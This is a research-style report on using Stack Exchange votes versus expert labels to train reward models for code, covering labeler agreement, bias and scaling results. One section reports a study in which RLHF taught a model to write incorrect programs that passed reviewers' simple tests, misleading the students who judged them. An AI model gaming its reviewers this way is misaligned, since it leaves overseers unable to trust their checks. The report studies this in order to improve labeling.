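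A reward model can always pick up voters' preference for answers that fill more of the screen, because length is visible in the text. Voters' preference for authors with high reputations may also affect the model, though less strongly. People with gold badges may share writing habits, such as putting the code first or linking to the documentation, and the model could learn to favor those habits in anyone's answers. That would do no harm if the habits go with better answers, but an assistant can easily copy them without the knowledge behind them.

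Before training a reward model on the votes, a developer could check how serious the bias toward early answers is. Stack Exchange's public data gives the time of every answer, so the developer could easily train a classifier to guess, from the text alone, which of two answers to a question came first. If the classifier did no better than chance, the advantage of being early would behave much like noise. If it were right 80% of the time, the reward model could learn the same clues and use them to predict votes, because early answers win more votes.

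## How reliable the experts' labels are

Someone who pays for labels can prevent several of these biases by shuffling the responses and hiding who wrote them and how other people voted, but the expert can still be wrong. Community signals only need to be as good as the labels they would replace, so expert labels should be tested in the same way as votes.

### Pairs with a known answer

Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, tested 18 programmers on CodePrefBench, a set of 1,364 pairs of programs. In 1,219 of the pairs, one program is better by a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's taste:

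- In 660 pairs, one program is correct and the other fails at least one test.
- In 352 pairs, both programs work, but one needs fewer processor instructions.
- In 207 pairs, a security scanner flagged one program, and the other is a repaired version that GPT-4o wrote and the scanner accepted.

The programmers were competent generalists. Two-thirds had computer science degrees, 95% had programmed for more than two years, and 43% rated their own Python as advanced. Three of them judged each pair, and the majority decided. Liu and colleagues count an undecided pair as half right, so their accuracy figures can be split into right, undecided and wrong:

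| | Accuracy | Right | Undecided | Wrong | Right when decided | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 84.9% | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 93% | 68.9% |
| Efficiency | 74.9% | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% | 78% | 81.2% |
| Security | 59.7% | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% | 87% | 99.5% |

The programmers were good judges of correctness, better than every model. On security, their accuracy was only 59.7%. Most of their errors came from seeing no difference between the programs, and they seldom chose the vulnerable one. They seemed unaware of what they were missing, since none of them reported low confidence on the security pairs.

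When the experts did choose, they picked the secure program 87% of the time, while votes on Stack Overflow's Java answers favored the secure answer about half the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the experts' advantage, because the two programs in a CodePrefBench security pair do the same job and differ mainly in the security fix, while two Stack Overflow answers can differ in many ways that affect votes.

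All ten larger models in the study beat the programmers on efficiency and security. These models date from 2024, so the programmers' lead on correctness may have disappeared since. The near-perfect security scores are probably less informative, because these pairs were easy for most models and a model wrote the repairs.

Each programmer took 7.8 minutes per pair on average, so the three who labeled each pair took 23.4 minutes in total. Liu and colleagues put the cost at $6.10 per pair, about a hundred times the cost of asking the model that performed best overall. They assumed California's minimum wage, so skilled programmers would presumably cost several times more. Even at $6.10, labeling the roughly 15 million Stack Exchange pairs in the WorldPM study would cost about $92 million.

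Security labels cost more. Each efficiency or security pair took about nine minutes per person, and only a quarter of the security pairs yielded a label that favors one program. Each such label therefore took about 100 minutes of work, or $27 at the same wage.

### How often experts agree

No independent measure supports the labels on the other 145 pairs in CodePrefBench. Liu and colleagues started with 309 programming tasks, had a model write several solutions to each, and paired the two that differed most. Three programmers then said which one they would use. The researchers kept only the pairs without conflicting choices, fewer than half of the total.

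Published agreement figures can hide this kind of selection. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset with 8,857 code pairs, labeled by people who have worked in software engineering. It reports a weighted kappa of 0.897 for these pairs, which is very high, since kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

But the researchers calculated it after cleaning the data. Three to five people judged each pair. The researchers kept the three judgments that agreed most, then dropped pairs on which even those three were far apart. If five people chose between two responses by flipping coins, at least three would always match, so keeping the three that agree most would make the coin flips look unanimous.

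Agreement can be much lower in less heavily filtered data. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports weighted kappas of 0.268 and 0.389 for two datasets of general requests. People may agree more about code, but the gap is a reason to ask for agreement figures from before the data was cleaned.

How much people agree about code depends heavily on what they are asked. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026), nine computer science students rated how readable 124 pieces of Java code were. Their agreement was only 0.23 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Raters agreed much more, at 0.75, on whether a summary covered what a piece of code does. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), three experts sorted 60 code-review comments into real bugs, valid suggestions and noise. Pairs of experts gave the same label 48% to 75% of the time.

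METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) tests people who know the code far better than a hired labeler would. METR, which evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three public Python projects to review code changes without knowing who or what had written them. The changes included 47 that people had written and the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers approved 68% of those 47.

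Some of those rejections are understandable, because the maintainers lacked their usual automated checks and a project's standards can change over time. The maintainers rated about 85% of these changes as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the objections were probably minor. Still, a dataset that recorded only "accept" or "reject" would have marked about a third of these changes as bad. It is easier to compare two responses consistently than to accept or reject a single one, which is one reason to collect preference pairs.

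Disagreement on this scale also limits how closely votes could match any one expert's labels.

### Users who can run both programs

A Stack Overflow vote doesn't show whether the voter ran the code. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) collected votes on a site built so that voters would run the code. A user types a request, and two unnamed models each write a program. The site runs both programs and shows the results only when both have finished, so the faster model gets no advantage. The user can try out the programs and edit the code, then choose one, call a tie, or reject both.

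Over five months in 2025, the site recorded more than 14,000 conversations. The researchers kept 4,731 votes from conversations in which the user had made at least two requests and the code had run. The votes came from unpaid users of the public site and from 15 volunteers, not from vetted experts. The researchers recruited the volunteers from an open-source community and gave them detailed guidelines.

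Two programmers with more than five years' experience then relabeled 470 of the comparisons without seeing the original votes. They agreed with each other 83.2% of the time and with the users 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, which also averages 83.2%. On average, then, the users' votes matched an expert's choice as often as the other expert's choice did.

This is probably the best evidence that volunteers can replace experts, but it doesn't apply easily to Stack Overflow because these users could see both programs running and had no vote totals, author names or earlier ranking to influence them. The result suggests that voting conditions may matter more than whether voters are paid.

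The agreement between experts and users also mostly concerns what people can see. Web design and games made up about half of the requests, and 72% of the recorded interactions with running programs lasted 30 seconds or less. Few security vulnerabilities would be visible in that time, so the experts and users could easily both have preferred a vulnerable program.

Zhuo and colleagues also had 15 general-purpose models predict the votes, first from the code alone and then with the programs' output, such as error messages and screenshots. The models could answer A, B or tie. Thirteen were more accurate with the output. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 54.6% to 63.8%, and that of the best model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, from 58.7% to 66.2%. The gains tended to be largest for diagrams, where Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 55.0% to 71.8%. The other two models, which are related, got worse, apparently because they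 handled the output badly. One of them fell from 57.3% to 46.8%.

So some votes that look like noise when a model's only input is the code are reasonable judgments of something missing from that input. The same is probably true of some votes and acceptance marks on Stack Overflow.

### Bugs that paid reviewers miss

Experts can agree because they are all right or because they all overlook the same thing. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience, spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review, and could run the code and look things up.

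Other contractors had edited the code to add subtle bugs. The reviewers caught far fewer of these than either ChatGPT or CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI had trained to criticize code. The contractors who added the bugs had been asked to find ones that a model sometimes missed, so the choice of bugs doesn't explain the gap. McAleese and colleagues attribute it mainly to the reviewers writing few comments, and then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries and the difficulty of some of the bugs.

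The models also reported more bugs that did not exist. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's review wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and reported fewer false bugs than CriticGPT alone.

In a second experiment, McAleese and colleagues looked at ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When a second contractor rated such answers without help, only 6% got a much lower rating. But when CriticGPT flagged a possible problem and a contractor checked it, the contractor agreed in 24% of cases that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. The two figures cover different selections of answers, and most of the answers were not about code. Even so, a second unaided rating made the labels look more reliable than they were.

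Security problems may also get past people who review code in public. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) examined AI-written changes that reorganize existing code. Projects merged 73.5% of them, including some that introduced warnings from Bandit, a security scanner for Python, without any visible discussion of security. Scanners raise false alarms, and a maintainer may have checked without writing anything down, so this doesn't show that the maintainers merged real vulnerabilities.

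### Models that learn to pass review

Labels can also become less accurate once a model trains on them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had ten students with Python experience judge whether a model's solutions to hard programming problems were correct. The students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

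The researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programs, so they imitated how students checked them. In a pilot study, each student typically wrote two or three simple tests. The researchers rewarded the model whenever a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem. The correlation between this reward and the students' judgments was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one student's judgments and another's.

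| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Students' judgments that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Incorrect programs that students approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The students' approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the share of correct programs barely changed. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so less effort doesn't explain the rise. The model's incorrect programs had become harder to read and often passed every test that a student wrote. When the researchers instead rewarded the model for passing all the tests, its programs became more correct, and its mistakes misled people far less often.

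The experiment used a small model and students working under time pressure, and the reward only imitated human judgment, but it is still good evidence that a reviewer's accuracy depends on what produced the code. A reviewer who catches 70% of incorrect programs today may catch only about half once a model has trained on that reviewer's judgments.

Votes have no obvious protection against this. If a voter checks an answer by running it once on a simple input, training on votes likewise rewards code that works once on a simple input. The studies of votes on Stack Overflow examined answers written mostly by people, so they can't show how well voters would judge answers from a model trained to get votes.

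### Judging the newest models

None of these experiments tests whether people can judge code from the strongest models of 2026. The most recent model in METR's study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the maintainers could still find faults in its work and that of four other models. The maintainers would have merged only about half of the AI-written changes that passed the benchmark's tests, after adjusting for their rejection of good human-written changes. Some of their objections were about style, but others were that the change didn't solve the problem or broke other code.

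These were small jobs, however. The human-written changes in METR's sample altered about 17 lines on average. A labeler who spends eight minutes on an agent's change to thousands of lines could check only a small part of it. The evidence therefore supports trusting experts who know the project to judge short changes, but we can infer little from it about large ones.

Newer models are not a complete substitute for human judges either. A study by He and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 as judges of code readability, code summaries and descriptions of code changes. None was consistently better than the older model judges, and even the best of those had agreed with human ratings less than another person did. These judgments are partly matters of taste, so the result does not show whether models are better at finding bugs.

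Laboratories now combine human and model review. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark of 731 tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Agents then ran the tests and inspected each project, and a researcher made the final judgment. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each task, forming their own opinions before seeing the automated analysis.

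The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken, and the engineers judged 249. The two groups differed most over tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers named this as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents and researcher. The correct labels aren't known, so the engineers may have been either more perceptive or too strict, but OpenAI describes the agents' labels as conservative.

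A combined review can also correct labels that come from tests. In *More Effort or a Different Model* (2026), agents and researchers checked 90 AI-written changes to Django, a framework for building websites, and reversed 11 labels. Eight changes that had failed a test were acceptable, usually because the test required a detail that nobody had asked for. The other three had passed every test but contained real faults.

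Experts can also write a scoring standard once instead of judging each response themselves. AI Beat (2026) reports that the AI company Cognition had more than 20 maintainers write scoring guides for its FrontierCode benchmark, with criteria including correct behavior and the risk of breaking existing features. An automated judge could apply one expert's guide to thousands of responses, but any mistake in the guide would affect all of their scores.

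*HelpSteer3-Preference* noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to label data, even though they had the strongest models.

### What an expert adds

Researchers can give instructions to paid experts, but not to people who voted years ago. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of instructions on models acting as judges. When they removed the sentence that named the quality to judge, one model's accuracy on the security pairs fell from 95.2% to 82.6%, and another's fell from 91.8% to 73.9%. People may respond differently, but they have little reason to look for security if they don't know it counts.

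This matters because most expert labels record which response is better overall. Suppose experts judge 1,000 pairs in which one program has a hidden vulnerability, and they notice security as often as the programmers in CodePrefBench did. They would choose the secure program for security reasons in 227 pairs and the insecure one in 34. In the other 739, they would see no difference in security and choose on other grounds, such as brevity. If they preferred the insecure program in more than about 63% of those 739 pairs, most of the expert labels would favor insecure code, just as votes might.

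A separate question about security would prevent this, because the experts could answer "no difference" without choosing a winner, but the instructions would have to include that question. For code, *HelpSteer3-Preference* added instructions about whether the code had enough comments and followed an established style, both of which volunteers can also see.

Experts can also record their reasons, which Stack Overflow votes don't include. The labelers for *HelpSteer3-Preference* explained each choice in one or two sentences. A developer could use such explanations to find labels based on a mistake, or to separate choices about security from choices about style.

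Experts are much less clearly worth the money on matters of taste. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) had 73 vetted programmers compare 2,944 pairs of Python programs that differed in qualities such as the number of comments. For one short program, one of the three experts who compared the versions strongly preferred extensive comments, and the other two preferred few. More skill would not settle that disagreement. If an assistant has to serve millions of programmers, many voters may represent their tastes better than three experts.

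Experts should have the clearest advantage over volunteers on hidden faults, but the evidence is incomplete. The programmers in CodePrefBench were generalists, and some of OpenAI's contractors didn't know the libraries they were reviewing. Security specialists would probably do better but cost more. Researchers could measure the advantage directly by showing specialists pairs of answers to the same Stack Overflow question, one secure and one insecure, and comparing their choices with the votes. None of the studies described here did this.

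## What reward models trained on votes learn to judge

A reward model trained on millions of pairs can become more accurate than the labels it learned from, or it can learn a bias that most voters share, so the error rates of voters and experts don't determine how well it will judge code. Researchers check which happens by training models on votes and testing them on pairs where they know the better response by other means.

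### Votes before scarcer labels

Askell and colleagues proposed preference model pretraining in 2021, using a mixture of pairs from Stack Exchange (about 70%), Reddit and Wikipedia. They took 1.1 million pairs of comments from Reddit and marked the comment with more upvotes in each pair as preferred. They also took 1.4 million pairs of passages from Wikipedia edits that undid suspected vandalism, and marked the repaired version as preferred.

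They also changed what the model had to learn from each pair. Suppose answer A has a higher score than answer B. They made two new pairs by putting "good" or "bad" in front of each answer, instead of training the model to rate A above B. In one pair, "good: A" is chosen over "bad: A", and in the other, "bad: B" is chosen over "good: B". The model learns only which word suits each answer and never compares A with B. An answer with 10 votes is "good" if its partner had 3 and "bad" if its partner had 40, so these labels require the model to learn much less than a full ranking.

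After fine-tuning on 500 pairs of other labels, models first trained on good/bad pairs were about 5 percentage points more accurate on average than models first trained on ranked pairs. After 5,000 pairs, the difference was about 2 points.

This is probably because good/bad labels leave the model less to unlearn than a full ranking does. In the experiment with made-up symbols, Askell and colleagues found that good/bad pairs prepared a model about as well as a moderately scrambled ranking. Converting rankings to good/bad labels therefore gives up some benefit when voters rank answers as the developer would, but limits the harm when they don't.

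The researchers trained models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters to measure the overall gain. The later tasks were judging summaries, choosing sensible continuations of a described event, and answering questions about ethics. With 500 labeled pairs from a later task, the public data clearly improved models above about a billion parameters but did not help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the larger models gained less from the public data. It is surprising that votes on programming questions help with any of these tasks, but the results don't show whether votes help a model judge programs.

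Votes look less useful when a model is trained only to score the winner above the loser. Askell and colleagues found that such a model learned the later task faster at first but eventually fell behind one that had skipped this stage. The gains appeared only when the model also had to predict the text of the better response. The researchers suspect that models trained on comparisons alone learn trivial features, such as length. Wang and colleagues later trained on comparisons alone and still saw gains, perhaps because they used more pairs and stronger models.

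Votes may not be the best way to choose the rejected response. In another experiment, Askell and colleagues kept the higher-voted Reddit comment in each pair and replaced the other with text from a model of about 3 billion parameters. A reward model first trained on these pairs did much better on the continuation task and somewhat better on the summaries than one first trained on the original pairs, with mixed results on ethics. The researchers suspect the gains came from learning to recognize model-written text, which appears in the first two tasks.

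A developer who did the same with code today would risk teaching the reward model that human code is better, which is often false. Askell and colleagues avoided this problem in a separate experiment on programs that pass or fail tests. They used only model-written programs, so that the reward model could not learn to treat human authorship as a sign of correctness.

### Whose votes to use

Votes from some sites train better reward models than votes from others. Wang and colleagues took 800,000 pairs each from Stack Exchange, Reddit and the question-and-answer site Quora, and trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each set. They also trained models on parts of Stack Exchange and compared them with ArmoRM, an existing open reward model of similar size. The table gives each model's accuracy in percent.

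| Test | Stack Exchange | Stack Overflow only | Mathematics site only | Reddit | Quora | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena users' choices | 62.8 | 63.3 | 62.9 | 55.1 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| Correct answers | 62.1 | 63.0 | 62.0 | 59.4 | 57.7 | 64.3 |
| RMB | 76.7 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 66.1 | 72.3 |
| RewardBench | 84.4 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 77.0 | 69.0 | 89.8 |
| RM-Bench | 72.5 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 60.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |

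Chatbot Arena is a public site where users compare answers from two unnamed chatbots. The second row averages five sets of answer pairs in which one is correct and the other is wrong. The last three rows are mixed benchmarks for reward models.

The reward model trained on Stack Exchange votes beat those trained on the other two sites on all five tests, and it beat ArmoRM on two. It is therefore possible to train a respectable general reward model without paying for labels.

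Stack Exchange's rules and moderation are one plausible reason for its lead. When Wang and colleagues removed pairs on which an existing reward model disagreed with the voters, the Quora-trained model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 69.0% to 85.4%, while the Stack Exchange-trained model's rose only from 84.4% to 84.9%. Part of the Quora gain may come from copying the existing model's preferences, but the Stack Exchange data clearly had less to gain from cleaning.

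Training on Stack Overflow gave little advantage over training on mathematics questions, even for picking correct answers. Wang and colleagues conclude that preferences transfer between subjects. But if votes on mathematics are about as useful as votes on programs, a model of this size is probably learning what a good answer looks like in general and not much about code, which is less encouraging for a coding assistant. However, only one of the five sets of correct and wrong answers concerns programming, so the difference there could be larger than the average.

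These labels also depend less on askers than those of Askell and colleagues, because Wang and colleagues count acceptance as one extra upvote, however popular the answer is. Acceptance alone can still decide which answer in a pair is preferred on questions with little activity, where many answers have no votes.

### What 15 million pairs teach about code

Wang and colleagues then trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs, using each pair once. Throughout training, they tested each model on pairs from other sources and measured its loss, the average penalty for disagreeing with the labels. Two of these test sets, MBPP-Plus and HumanEvalPack, pair a correct program with an incorrect one.

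The smallest model did not improve on either coding test or on any other test with a definite right answer. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slowly on MBPP-Plus but got worse on the harder HumanEvalPack as it trained on more votes. The 72-billion-parameter model improved steadily on both coding tests and on the four other tests with right answers, which cover mathematics, science, general knowledge and following instructions.

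The 7-billion-parameter model's loss could have risen even if the model didn't pick the wrong program more often. If it scores a wrong program half a point above the right one, the loss is about 0.97, and if the gap grows to 3 points, the loss is about 3.05, but each case counts as one mistake. The model may only have become more confident in the same errors, which would still be harmful in reinforcement learning, where the size of the scores matters.

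Size may matter because a reward model can only learn to reward what it can detect. A model that can't determine whether a program runs correctly has to fit the votes using something easier to detect, such as the amount of explanation. A more capable model can detect that the winning programs work more often, even though nobody labeled them as correct. People who favor replacing experts with votes would predict this pattern. The 72-billion-parameter model is from the 2024 Qwen2.5 family, and current models are much better at analyzing code, so they might learn more from the same votes.

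A Chatbot Arena user asked for a concise script that copies the text of a link when someone points at it and presses a key combination. The user chose a short script that could never find the link. The large vote-trained model gave this script a score of −0.66 and the longer, working alternative 1.42, which corresponds to an 89% probability that the working script would win. Wang and colleagues picked this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the model would correct such a mistake.

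They also report that the 72-billion-parameter model's training loss dropped abruptly after about 12.6 million pairs. They interpret the drop as a sign that the model had begun to represent preferences in a more general way. It happened in one run, which isn't enough to tell whether training on more votes would produce another.

### How much votes add to other labels

A developer would rarely stop at votes. Wang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned vote-trained models on three other datasets and compared them with models that had gone straight from language training to the same data:

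- HelpSteer2 has about 7,000 comparisons by trained people who followed guidelines. Wang and colleagues call these expert labels, but they cover general requests and are not the judgments of skilled programmers.
- UltraFeedback has about 100,000 pairs, with labels from a language model.
- RLHFlow is a public collection of about 800,000 pairs.

The table shows how often each reward model picked the correct program, first without votes and then with them. A random choice would be right 50% of the time.

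| Later labels | 7 billion, MBPP-Plus | 7 billion, HumanEvalPack | 72 billion, MBPP-Plus | 72 billion, HumanEvalPack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (7,000) | 72.2 → 73.6 | 57.7 → 61.0 | 70.5 → 78.8 | 60.8 → 69.3 |
| UltraFeedback (100,000) | 69.8 → 73.6 | 59.2 → 62.9 | 75.0 → 79.5 | 67.3 → 70.2 |
| RLHFlow (800,000) | 75.1 → 76.8 | 65.4 → 67.8 | 82.3 → 82.4 | 72.2 → 73.5 |

Votes helped in every case, but they helped the large model less as the later labels became more plentiful. On MBPP-Plus, the large model gained more than 8 percentage points with 7,000 comparisons and almost nothing with 800,000 pairs. The HumanEvalPack percentages are consistent with a test of 456 pairs, which would give each score a margin of error of about 4 points, so the smallest HumanEvalPack gains may be due to chance.

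Without prior training on votes, the 72-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on HelpSteer2 scored slightly lower on MBPP-Plus than the 7-billion-parameter model. HelpSteer2's seven thousand general comparisons were apparently too few to bring out what the larger model had learned about programs. When both models were trained on votes first, the larger one scored about 5 points higher.

Training on votes first closed much of the gap between the large model trained on 7,000 comparisons and the one trained on 800,000 pairs, about 70% on MBPP-Plus and 75% on HumanEvalPack. That is a good result for free data, but training on the 800,000 pairs without any votes still worked better than training on 15 million votes followed by either smaller dataset. A developer who can afford hundreds of thousands of other labels may have little use for votes when training a model to judge correctness.

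Fine-tuning on other labels can also weaken an ability learned from votes. The vote-trained models were right about 90% of the time on a test where one of two responses contained planted factual errors. After fine-tuning on the other datasets, the 72-billion-parameter model was right only 79% to 85% of the time. For detecting such errors, training on votes alone might work better.

Wang and colleagues also used votes to help train the reward model for one of their own assistants, a 32-billion-parameter model. It scored 64.5 on an internal coding benchmark, compared with 56.6 for an assistant whose reward model was trained only on in-house labels. An AI judge scored the answers, so some of the gain could come from how they were presented.

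A more accurate reward model doesn't guarantee a better assistant. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained one 13-billion-parameter reward model on UltraFeedback and another on a mixture that added Stack Exchange votes and four other datasets. The mixture raised accuracy on RewardBench from 61.0% to 79.8%. But the assistant trained with the mixture's reward model scored slightly lower on average than the assistant trained with the UltraFeedback one, at 61.6 against 62.2.

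### Length and formatting

In the Stack Exchange pairs as a whole, the longer answer wins more often than the shorter one, contrary to the worry in the discussion of insecure code that votes would teach reward models to favor short answers. Wang and colleagues think this is partly because a longer answer tends to reflect more effort. A reward model that favors length could score the careful certificate fix above the trust-all code, but it would equally favor a trust-all answer with a long explanation.

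Reward models exaggerate this preference. Wang and colleagues found that the models' predictions were more strongly correlated with length than the voters' choices were. The same was true, to a lesser extent, of formatting such as lists, headings and bold text.

For example, suppose the longer answer wins 60% of the time, and a reward model can detect only an answer's length. The model matches the votes most often by always picking the longer answer, so a mild preference among the voters becomes an absolute rule in the model. As the model learns to detect other reasons for the votes, it can begin to pick the shorter answer when that one is better.

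Very early in training, one model was already right on 82% of the pairs in which the longer answer had won, but on only 57% of those in which the shorter answer had won. With more data, accuracy on the first group stayed about level, while accuracy on the second rose slowly. Larger models also relied less on length than smaller ones. The improvement with more data is direct evidence that more votes weaken a crude rule such as preferring the longer answer. But if voters nearly always preferred some insecure coding habit, the data would contain few pairs that could correct the model.

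Wang and colleagues had an assistant write 256 responses to each prompt and let reward models from different points in training choose the best. The chosen responses became shorter as the number of votes grew. The number of votes that produced the best results differed between two benchmarks with AI judges. On AlpacaEval, whose judge favors long answers, the 72-billion-parameter model did best after 600,000 pairs, 4% of the total. On Arena-Hard, whose instructions call for concise answers, it kept improving until about 10 million.

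### Agreement with expert labels

Style might also explain why more votes didn't bring the models closer to people's judgments on open-ended requests. If a test's judges like long answers and the model is losing its taste for them, the model will look worse even as it improves in other ways. To check this, Wang and colleagues adjusted for style in two steps:

1. For each pair in a test set, they took the difference between the model's two scores, along with the differences in length and in the number of lists, headings and bold passages.
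2. They fitted the weights that best predicted the test's labels from all of these differences together.

If the labels depend on length, the fitted weights account for that, and the model no longer loses marks for ignoring it.

The adjustment made a large difference when the labels came from Chatbot Arena users or GPT-4, but hardly any when they came from HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues suggest that strict quality control made the HelpSteer2 labels less sensitive to style. That explanation favors paying for labels, because it would mean that trained people with instructions were less swayed by appearance than casual users or an AI judge. The three datasets also contain different responses, so the labelers may not be the only cause of the difference.

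The same result weakens style as an explanation for the lack of progress. The vote-trained models didn't agree more with the HelpSteer2 labels as their training data grew from a few million pairs to 15 million, and adjusting for length and formatting barely changed that. Wang and colleagues call the lack of improvement an open question and suspect that preferences other than style also conflict.

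### Harmful requests and insecure code

Three of the benchmarks also have "safety" sections, but these test how a model judges responses to harmful requests, such as a request for help building a weapon. They don't test whether the model can detect vulnerabilities in code, so a reward model could get a perfect score on all of them and still prefer the trust-all certificate code.

The results were mixed. With more votes, the 72-billion-parameter model did as well as before or better at recognizing responses to requests that really were harmful, but it became too cautious, and so less accurate, on innocent requests that only sound harmful. Adding other labels afterwards did not produce a consistent pattern. On one test of harmlessness, votes raised the large model's accuracy from 69.4% to 70.3% when it was fine-tuned on HelpSteer2, but lowered it from 69.6% to 68.4% when it was fine-tuned on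 UltraFeedback.

### Later challenges to scale

Two studies, published a couple of months after WorldPM, question whether a developer needs so many votes, but neither repeats the experiment with Stack Exchange data.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), who are not the team behind CodePrefBench, collected preference pairs from more than 40 public sources for *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to a small starting set did not improve the reward model. It improved steadily when they checked and corrected the pairs first, and about 290,000 corrected pairs were enough to beat the best earlier open reward model, which was almost nine times as large.

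Liu and colleagues have people label some pairs, use language models to label more with those human labels as examples, and then use reward models to choose which remaining pairs to keep. In one comparison, labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the average score by 0.4 points. The gain was 3.2 points when the labelers also had guidelines for each pair, search engines, and language models that could run code. Liu and colleagues put the cost at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, compared with an estimated $6.10 for three programmers in CodePrefBench.

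Liu and colleagues' result challenges the idea that having more data makes checking unnecessary, but over 99% of their pairs contain text written by language models. Many of the original labels also came from models, which may share mistakes that voters don't. Liu and colleagues see their result as partly consistent with WorldPM, which also found that some abilities do not improve with more data.

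They also trained a separate reward model on each of several public datasets and averaged its accuracy over seven benchmarks. The model trained on eli5_rlhf, which consists of Reddit answers presumably ranked by votes, scored 64.7, slightly above HelpSteer2 at 63.6 but below the newer HelpSteer3 at 68.2. The datasets differ in size and subject, so the comparison is rough, but "expert" labels evidently vary enough for a free source to beat some of them.

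Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, went further and replaced votes in the first stage of training. They took responses from many language models and trained a reward model to recognize when two came from the same one, so nobody had to say which response was better. They then used a small set of human rankings to teach the reward model which differences matter.

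Their 7-billion-parameter model beat the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM by an average of 5.8 percentage points on preference tests. The comparison is not quite equal, because their model scores a response by comparing it with a reference answer, which an ordinary reward model doesn't see. A developer would need a good reference answer for each prompt used in training. Still, the result suggests that votes are only one of several cheap ways to prepare a reward model, as the 2021 experiment with human and model-written comments had hinted.

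### Preparation or replacement

The evidence is much stronger for training on votes before expert labels than for replacing expert labels with votes. When the model was large and few other labels were available, training on votes substantially improved how well it recognized correct programs. Wang and colleagues call large-scale training on votes a crucial step before training on human preference datasets.

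None of these studies compares a reward model trained only on votes with one trained on skilled programmers' labels, so none directly tests whether votes can replace expert labels. In the closest comparison, votes contributed more knowledge of code than the paid labels in HelpSteer2 did, but those labels cover general requests, which makes them a weak baseline for a coding test.

More votes also helped the large model recognize correct programs, but developers need that help least because they can often check correctness by running tests. The extra votes did little for open-ended judgments, which have no such check. Wang and colleagues think that better ways of collecting labels will improve those judgments more than additional data will. For code, votes are therefore most useful for judging correctness when tests can't be run, such as when a fragment won't run without the rest of the asker's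 program. MBPP-Plus and HumanEvalPack don't measure that ability, because every program in them is complete enough to test.

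## Whether assistants trained on votes write better or safer code

Only one of the studies described here that trained an assistant on Stack Exchange votes ran the assistant's code, and none checked that code for vulnerabilities. The experiments also date from 2022 to 2024 and used models far weaker than current ones. They are better evidence of how training on votes can go wrong than of how much a current assistant would gain.

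### Coding scores before and after

Ivison and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison. They trained a separate copy of Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter assistant built on Meta's Llama 2, on each of 14 preference datasets, including one of 500,000 pairs of Stack Exchange answers labeled by votes. They then tested each copy on two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. A problem counts as solved if at least one of ten attempts passes all the tests, and the coding score is the average of the percentages solved in the two sets.

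They used two training methods. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant without a reward model, making the chosen answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning, uses a reward model trained on the pairs. To compare the methods, they cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs.

| Source of labels | DPO, larger set | DPO, at most 60,908 pairs | PPO, at most 60,908 pairs |
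|---|---|---|---|
| None (Tülu 2 before this training) | 45.1 | 45.1 | 45.1 |
| Stack Exchange votes | 39.6 | 42.4 | 46.4 |
| HH-RLHF (human annotators) | 43.6 | 44.2 | 45.9 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 (users) | 45.9 | 45.9 | 46.4 |
| Nectar (AI labels) | 43.2 | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| UltraFeedback (AI labels) | 45.9 | 45.9 | 47.7 |

Training on votes with DPO made the assistant worse at coding, and the larger set of votes made it worse than the smaller one did. With PPO, the same votes raised its score slightly, to about the same level as human annotators' labels did.

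DPO may lower the coding score partly because it trains the assistant toward answers written by forum users. These often give only a fragment of the code, while the coding tests need complete functions. PPO instead trains the assistant on answers it generates itself. The forum answers can't be the whole explanation, though, because DPO also lowered the coding score with Nectar, whose answers come from language models.

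The scoring could also exaggerate the fall. Preference training tends to make a model's answers more alike, and ten similar attempts are less likely to include a correct one than ten varied attempts. A user who reads only one answer might notice less of a difference.

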